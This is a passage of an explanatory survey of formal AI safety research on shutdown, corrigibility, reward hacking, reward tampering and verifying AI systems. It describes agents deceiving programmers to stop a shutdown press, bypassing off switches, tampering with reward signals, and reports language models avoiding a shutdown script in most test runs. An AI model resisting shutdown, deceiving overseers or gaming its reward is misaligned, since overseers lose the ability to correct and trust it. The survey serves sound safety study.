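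This is the strongest of his objections, but defenders can accept most of it by treating random goals as a starting point that training has to move a system away from. In Tarsney's version of the argument, if agents tend to seek power by default, developers can't be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably training works, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether removing such tendencies will be hard.

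The step from ordinary power-seeking to catastrophe also depends on how much power an AI system could realistically get. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty, so an expected-utility maximiser would never prefer another position. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt at it is worth 0. An agent that expects a utility of 0.6 from leaving people in charge makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 60%, and one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. An agent that already cares about people would probably expect a high utility from leaving them in charge, while one with very different goals might expect almost none. If future AI agents face many strong rivals and can't hope for anything close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental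 convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how they will behave.

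## Mathematical models of shutting down or correcting an AI

Developers who can't be sure that training has removed an AI system's tendency to seek power could still keep an off switch, but it only helps if the system lets them use it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a mathematical problem. They called a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, and they studied the crudest correction, a button that shuts the system down. They looked for a utility function under which an agent would:

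1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
3. have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to;
4. build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Programmers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This is harder with an agent that could disable the button, deceive the people who might press it, or build another agent without one.

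### Why a reward for shutdown fails

Soares and colleagues proved that simply rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. In their 2015 model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It gets its normal utility if the button isn't pressed, and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if it is. If $c$ is too low, the agent will give up some of its normal utility to prevent the press, and if $c$ is too high, it will give up some to cause the press.

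Suppose that the agent's work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By spending 1 unit's worth of effort on deceiving them, the agent can change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9. Its expected utility is then

- $5 + 0.5c$ if it leaves the programmers alone,
- $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c$ if it talks them out of pressing,
- $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c$ if it provokes them into pressing.

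The agent prevents the press if the reward $c$ is below 7.75 and provokes it if $c$ is above 10.25. Between these values it behaves well, but the range shrinks as the agent gets better at deception. If deceiving the programmers lowers its utility by only 0.2, the range is 9.55 to 10.05. The right reward also changes over time. If the agent's prospects improve until its work is worth 20, a reward of 10 is far too low. An agent with too high a reward might even deliberately cause harm to make people shut it down.

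Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception don't solve this either, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends their negative results to environments that the agent can only partly observe. In these environments, shutting down earns 0 forever, while some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward, so an agent that only maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer shutdown to catastrophe.

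Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system its own shutdown as its only final goal. They argue that this would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals and provide a trip wire, since a system that gained the ability to escape its developers' control would use that ability to shut itself down. They also argue that they can answer the objection that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down.

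### Balancing the two outcomes

Soares and colleagues also examined a more careful method called utility indifference, which their co-author Stuart Armstrong had developed. The agent gets its normal utility $U_N$ if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a utility for shutting down, $U_S$, plus a correction that depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

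The first term compensates the agent for the work it loses, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even a little utility to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down properly after a press, because its actions can no longer change the correction.

But this agent chooses its first action as if nobody would ever press the button, which causes two problems. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra time, and the agent won't spend that time, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. The method therefore fails the fourth requirement.

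The other problem is that the agent may try to "manage the news". Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could also build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values this plan at 10, because the coin must have landed heads if the button was not pressed. Such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case except the best one.

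Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from managing the news. They considered the building-site problem harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. It is also unclear how much work an agent should give up to keep its button working. An agent willing to give up any amount might use up valuable resources checking the button again and again. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

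### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked the narrower question of whether an agent with a correct reward function will learn to avoid being interrupted if people sometimes have to interrupt it while it is learning.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its job, it may learn to stay indoors, depending on its learning algorithm.

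Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the action earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each algorithm moves the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

For Q-learning, $a'$ is the best available next action, even if the robot does something else. For Sarsa, it is the action the robot actually takes next. In a single trip without discounting, once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning always uses the 1, so going out still looks better than sorting. Sarsa uses each value half the time, which averages 0.5, so the robot stays in.

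Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change. After an interruption, the modified version updates the table with the action that the robot's own policy would have picked. The proofs assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it never stops exploring. To leave room for exploration, the button must sometimes fail at first, with its reliability rising towards 100% over time.

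They also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. But they left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. These include the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models.

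*AGI Safety Literature Review* calls this approach "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if it were certain that no interruption will come, and so has no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong note that people who interrupted a robot at 2 a.m. every night would want it to leave its work in a safe state beforehand, and that this might need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

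An agent could also have a positive reason to accept shutdown if it thought that people knew something it didn't. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately (which bypasses the off switch), switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

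Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $6 - 4 = 2$, and switching off is worth 0. The robot can also leave its off switch working and wait for the person to decide. If she knows the true value, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, which is 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational in this way, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

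People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e,$$

which beats acting at once only while $e$ is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, the person would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. If it were completely sure, any chance of a mistake would be a reason to bypass her.

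In real decisions, people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by letting the probability $\pi(U)$ that the person permits an action rise smoothly with its value $U$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

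where $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's value. The second is what waiting would cost if she pressed the switch at random.

This kind of robot doesn't always obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. *Human Control* (2023) similarly judges an agent by outcomes, and counts a shutdown problem as solved if the expected utility for people is not negative. These requirements are weaker than the 2015 list, which requires the agent to shut down whenever someone presses the button.

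Designers can make the robot safer by making it less certain, but it may then perform worse. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, and switching the robot off yields 0. The action is good 90% of the time, but the designers make the robot believe the chance is only 50%. The robot then waits for approval from a person who errs 20% of the time, and it gains 7 on average, whereas acting at once would have gained 8. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the designers' task as finding a fine balance between too much certainty and too little.

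The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot could learn the action's value elsewhere, it might disable its switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the robot has private information. A perfectly rational person may then press the switch at the wrong time because she can't see what the robot sees, so the robot may again have a reason to bypass her.

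### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the robot in the off-switch game has to be uncertain about the right things. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

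The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever the person tells it. When $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, so it contributes an average loss of 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because the best possible result is 2. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The robot learns something about $\theta$ from the person's order, but it prefers to carry on for either value.

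If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take a route on which the button doesn't work if one is available. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference. The robot accepted shutdown when avoiding the button was slightly worse for it, but avoided the button for even a trivial gain, such as spare parts from the button itself.

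Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems remain true, since they assume that the robot's beliefs about the person's values are correct. But Carey argued that people need an off switch most when those beliefs are wrong. A robot that gave some probability to a sign error could learn from the person's orders, but programmers would have to anticipate every such error or make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter. He thought reasoning over so many possibilities was intractable, and argued for switches that work as long as one small, verified part of the system is correct.

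### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approached the problem from the other direction and asked which kinds of preferences would make an agent leave its button alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the first of his theorems. The agent can do nothing about the button, lower the probability that someone presses it, or raise that probability. Thornley makes six assumptions about it:

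- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It favours a higher chance of getting something it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if a gamble shifts probability between prizes that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about what happens after it interferes with the button, but not about the interference itself.

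Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and it tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

The agent therefore has to lack a preference between the two. This is hard to arrange if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose it likes coins and is indifferent between shutting down with 2 coins and continuing to run with 5. Adding a coin to either option breaks the tie, just as a small change broke the balance in the earlier example, where the reward had to be almost exactly 10. Thornley argued that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

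He also argued that patient agents will give up more to influence whether they are shut down, much as Omohundro's chess robot gave up a game for repairs only if it was patient. Developers who want an agent to carry out long projects need it to be patient.

Thorstad accepts the proof but questions the sixth assumption. He argues that people will usually ask an agent to shut down before they force it to. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and defying them. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. Thornley had already argued that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that developers need this special training only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe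 and ignore requests to stop, which is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment.

This is a good objection to using the theorem alone as evidence of existential risk. It is less reassuring to someone designing an off switch, because requests don't influence Carey's faulty robot.

Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered more questions in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

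Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen, or why people wanted it. The models may have been trying to finish their task rather than to survive. But Thornley's theorem doesn't require a desire to survive, since wanting to finish a task is enough to make an agent prefer to keep running.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

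Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that adding together separate utilities for work and shutdown can't make a robot both useful and willing to shut down, unless its preference about shutdown depends on the instruction it receives. The paper proposes ranking considerations in strict order, so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one. If obeying the shutdown button ranked first, however, the robot might keep checking endlessly, a problem Soares and colleagues warned about.

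Thornley proposes giving up completeness. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) want agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers 5 coins to 3 if it runs for ten steps either way, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because adding a coin to the shorter run doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent therefore has no reason to give up coins to make its run longer or shorter.

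Thornley and colleagues measure whether an agent is neutral, meaning that it picks randomly between the available run lengths, and useful, meaning that it collects nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length it gets. To train agents to be neutral, they reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. Simple agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, learned to be both neutral and useful.

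Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural-network agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models were given an unfamiliar choice in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The new training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. For each model, the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

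The training clearly carried over to a new situation, but a 23% or 30% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high for a dangerous system. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between options in a prompt is very different from having the means to disable a real off switch.

An old objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to make itself worse off. An agent with no preference between short and long runs might swap a short run with 2 coins for a long run with 5, then swap that for a short run with 1 coin, which is worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing any option it likes less. Whether trained agents would learn this rule while keeping their preferences incomplete is an empirical question.

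Thorstad's main criticism of the proposal is that it reduces performance too much. Usefulness in this sense compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time, so it doesn't count the benefit of running for longer. For example, if an agent can either collect 1 coin in a short run or press a button that extends the run and gives it access to more coins, it gets no credit for pressing the button.

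| | Always extends the run | Picks a length at random |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 100% | 100% |
| Neutrality | none | maximum |
| Average coins if the long run offers 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average coins if the long run offers 99 | 99 | 50 |

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss in the table arises only when the agent can decide how long it runs, so developers could avoid much of it by deciding that themselves. But they would then also have to maintain the agent. For example, if a breakdown counted as the end of a run, Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to go to the repair shop.

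## Proofs about flawed objectives and about verifying safety in advance

An off switch lets people stop an AI system after they have given it the wrong goal. Researchers have also tried to prove how much damage a wrong goal does if nobody stops the system, and to work out whether developers could prove a system safe before turning it on.

### Objectives that leave something out

Much of what people want from an AI system is hard to measure, so developers often give it a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for the real aim. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that are correct but incomplete. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world but tells a robot to raise only some of them. The robot raises those as far as it can, and because resources are limited, it can eventually raise one attribute only by lowering another.

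Suppose $x$ and $y$ are amounts of two goods, their total value to the person is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, and $x + y = 2$. The best division is one unit of each, which is worth 2. A robot that maximises $x$ alone moves from there to (2, 0), which is worth about 1.41. But if the robot starts with very little $x$, the person benefits at first.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.79 |
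| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Someone who reviewed the robot's work while $x$ was below 1 would find nothing wrong. The final increase in $x$, from 1.9 to 2, does almost as much damage as the increase from 1 to 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. They also worked out the conditions under which this must leave the person arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes she leaves out. The conditions are that any large enough change to the world is impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, $y$ can't go below 0, so the person never loses more than about 0.59 compared with the best division. If the value were $\ln x + \ln y$ instead, it would fall without limit as $y$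 approached 0.

The requirement about large changes holds if, for instance, people value each extra unit of something less as they get more of it. Without diminishing returns, the proxy may do no harm. If the value were $x + y$, going from (1, 1) to (2, 0) would leave it unchanged, and if it were $x^2 + y^2$, the value would double. Most things people want probably have diminishing returns. It is more doubtful that a real system would keep optimising one fixed proxy indefinitely.

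Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the system maximises any two of these, the total of all four eventually falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could keep every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy would be a real gain, but it would have to avoid affecting things that nobody had listed. Alternatively, the person could keep updating the proxy, or switch the robot off at (1, 1). This second remedy fails if the robot destroys much of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$, because it can do serious harm before the first review. They therefore assume that the robot sacrifices other attributes only as far as the proxy requires. The person then benefits if she always names the attributes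 that matter most to her at that point, provided that the robot works slowly compared with her reviews and lets her change its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with others that discuss limiting how hard an AI system optimises.

A proxy can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for reaching its goal and then needs 100,000 steps to reach it again, an average of 0.01 points a step. If the designer adds 1 point for every step the agent spends at a workshop on the way, where it collects its tools, it scores highest by staying there forever.

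### Hackable rewards

Developers usually stop training long before a system has optimised its proxy completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore looked for proxies on which no improvement, however small, could make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

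$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the expected total rewards of policy $\pi$ under the first and second reward functions. The pair is unhackable if the two functions never rank two policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

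If the robot can also leave things to chance, even the proxy that rewards two rooms becomes hackable.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and toss a coin to decide about the attic | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A robot that stopped cleaning the kitchen so that it could always clean the attic would double its proxy reward but leave the house dirtier.

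Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this can happen in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, including those that use chance, then either one of them scores every policy the same or both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) An agent learns nothing from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks policies the same way as the true reward, such as the true reward doubled, is no simpler. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward depends on how often a policy takes each action in each state. Small changes in a policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in many directions, so if two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some change raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other.

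Restricting the set of policies can help. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, such as the cleaning robot's eight policies that don't use chance, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But finding a useful proxy can be difficult. If the owner values the kitchen at 2 and the other two rooms at 1 and 1.5, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because the kitchen alone is now worth more than the other two rooms together.

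The theorem still applies if the comparison includes only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because both restrictions allow small changes in probabilities. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead compares just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best according to a corrected proxy. It proves that the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to these two, so if switching from the reference policy to the other one raises the proxy reward, it can't lower the true reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to other policies that training might produce along the way.

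Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes would count as hackable if some policy left the dishes dirty but solved climate change, even though a robot is very unlikely to come across such a policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

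### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Even a perfect measure fails if the agent can tamper with it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term "wireheading" for this kind of reward hacking, in which an agent manipulates how its reward is measured. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that advanced agents would have an incentive to do this.

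In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit all of its past rewards. If the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3, it gets a reward of 1, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. No experiment could refute the hypothesis about the camera, because every reward passes through the camera.

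The agent then has a reason to keep control of the camera and to treat people who might take the paper away as a threat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even the possibility of future tampering would give an agent reasons to preserve itself and to deceive people in the meantime.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Slightly simplified, they are:

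1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself.
4. It can test this hypothesis at little cost.
5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that some achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
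6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

Even an advanced agent might not form good hypotheses about the source of its reward. Turner warns that trained systems may not pursue reward, and an agent that isn't trying to get reward has little reason to wonder where it comes from. Cohen replies by imagining an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. It can do well only by working out what earns reward in each game, and he expects it to find the same strategy effective elsewhere. This is a good reply for agents that learn from reward as they work, but it is less convincing for a language model that stops learning before its release, because such a model receives no further reward to try to control.

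Not every capable agent has to explore rationally either. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that, in theory, doesn't. Neither does a quantilizer, which chooses at random among the better actions a person might take instead of searching for the best one. Developers often get a similar effect by penalising a system for straying too far from human behaviour. Cohen also considers very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem. He gives a deliberately optimistic 40% chance that the assumption of rational exploration fails for at least 40% of them, but only a 5% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He expects imitation to become much less useful once agents generally outperform people.

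Whether the assumption about bias holds depends on what the agent has experienced. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that stores the result. Cohen accepts that such an agent would probably never consider the signal, but argues that agents doing economically useful work will mostly need a model of the real world, which includes the computer that delivers their reward.

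An agent that plans far ahead has more reason to run a test, because it gives up only a few moments of reward for knowledge it can use for years. A myopic agent, which cares only about the next few minutes, might lose more reward from the same test than it could gain. Cohen also acknowledges that an agent can't run the experiment if it has stopped learning, but he expects most developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning.

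The assumption about what is possible puts the burden of proof on anyone who says an agent can't reach its reward signal. Cohen thinks developers could meet it with what he calls boxed myopic AI. They would seal the AI system and its operator in a room, end the session if anything threatened the seal, and build the agent to optimize only for reward within the session. He doubts many developers would do this unless a law required it.

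The assumption about winning games is nearly true by definition, because Cohen counts an agent as dangerously advanced only if it could take over the world. That leaves open whether anyone will build such an agent, and whether it would face only weaker opponents. People might have other powerful AI systems on their side, though Cohen doubts that most arrangements with several agents would help.

Four of the six assumptions include a word like "likely" or "probably", so Cohen and his co-authors offer an argument based on a formal model rather than a theorem about real systems. Their point about the camera is hard to dispute, but the step from there to a catastrophe is less certain, because developers could make agents that are myopic, boxed or tied to human behaviour.

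Some other safeguards look weaker. Cohen points out that an agent could set up a helper program to keep protecting the reward after the agent is switched off. Soares and colleagues required an agent's successors to obey shutdown commands too, to guard against this kind of problem. Everitt and colleagues proposed agents that judge every plan by their current reward function, so they gain nothing by rewriting it. Cohen objects that such an agent could still tamper with the observations that the function uses. He adds that Everitt and colleagues' solution to that problem requires a perfect model of the environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

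There is still little direct evidence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* described demonstrations of wireheading as limited. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Africa and Ting observed grade inflation when a model's grades for its own work set its reward, and other researchers found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Grade inflation is a mild version of what Cohen and his co-authors predict, because a model that grades its own work already controls its reward and doesn't have to discover how the reward reaches it or take control from anyone.

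### Why no program can check every program

Ideally, developers would find out whether a system is dangerous before running it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general method can do this. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a program existed, someone could write another that asked it for a prediction about itself and then did the opposite. Alfonseca and colleagues reason as follows:

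1. Suppose that a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and, if $T$ stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if $T$ stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ stops.
5. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

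The proof rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but developers can still prove things about particular programs. They can show, for example, that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. But if $T$ searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, mathematicians don't know whether $T$ would ever stop, so nobody can say whether the program built from it would ever cause harm. The developers can refuse to run that program. A checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless need never approve a harmful one, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

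Developers can also design systems to make such questions easier to answer. If a computer stops every program after an hour, anyone can find out whether $T$ would finish in time by running $T$ by itself for an hour. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, likewise notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs", even though it concludes that people can't contain powerful AI systems.

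Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that engineers can prove some programs correct, as they do for train scheduling, but only if the programs and their inputs belong to very restricted classes. They argue that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical obstacle, but the theorem doesn't show that every property of such a machine is unprovable. For example, a computer with no network connection can run any program, but none can send an email as long as the isolation works as designed.

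Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the search for "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping, among those with the same number of states. No general procedure can identify these machines. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that a machine found in 1989 was the five-state busy beaver. Researchers can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this proof came 35 years after the machine was found, and a five-state machine is far simpler than any modern AI system.

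*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, covers many other theorems about what AI systems or their designers can't do. They found that some of the theorems are too specific, or depend too much on implicit assumptions, to apply widely. They also concluded that the purely logical theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security. Engineers in other fields rarely have such guarantees either and usually aim for a very small probability of failure under stated conditions.

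### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building systems together with the means of proving them safe, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification states what the system must or must not bring about. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

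Take a delivery vehicle that must never hit a stationary obstacle. Its top speed is 10 metres per second, it reacts within 0.2 seconds, and its brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. It can therefore always stop within

$$10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 14.5 \text{ metres}.$$

If the vehicle's sensors always detect obstacles 15 metres away, and a simple controller enforces the speed limit and applies the brakes, the vehicle meets the specification. The proof holds even if a neural network that nobody understands chooses the route.

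On ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 52 metres to stop. The calculation would still be correct, but it would rest on a wrong world model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that developers be cautious where they can and model more possible effects than will actually occur. Allowing for ice would cut the vehicle's top speed to about 5.3 metres per second. The specification also has gaps, because a vehicle could stop on a railway line or hit a child who runs into the road without violating it.

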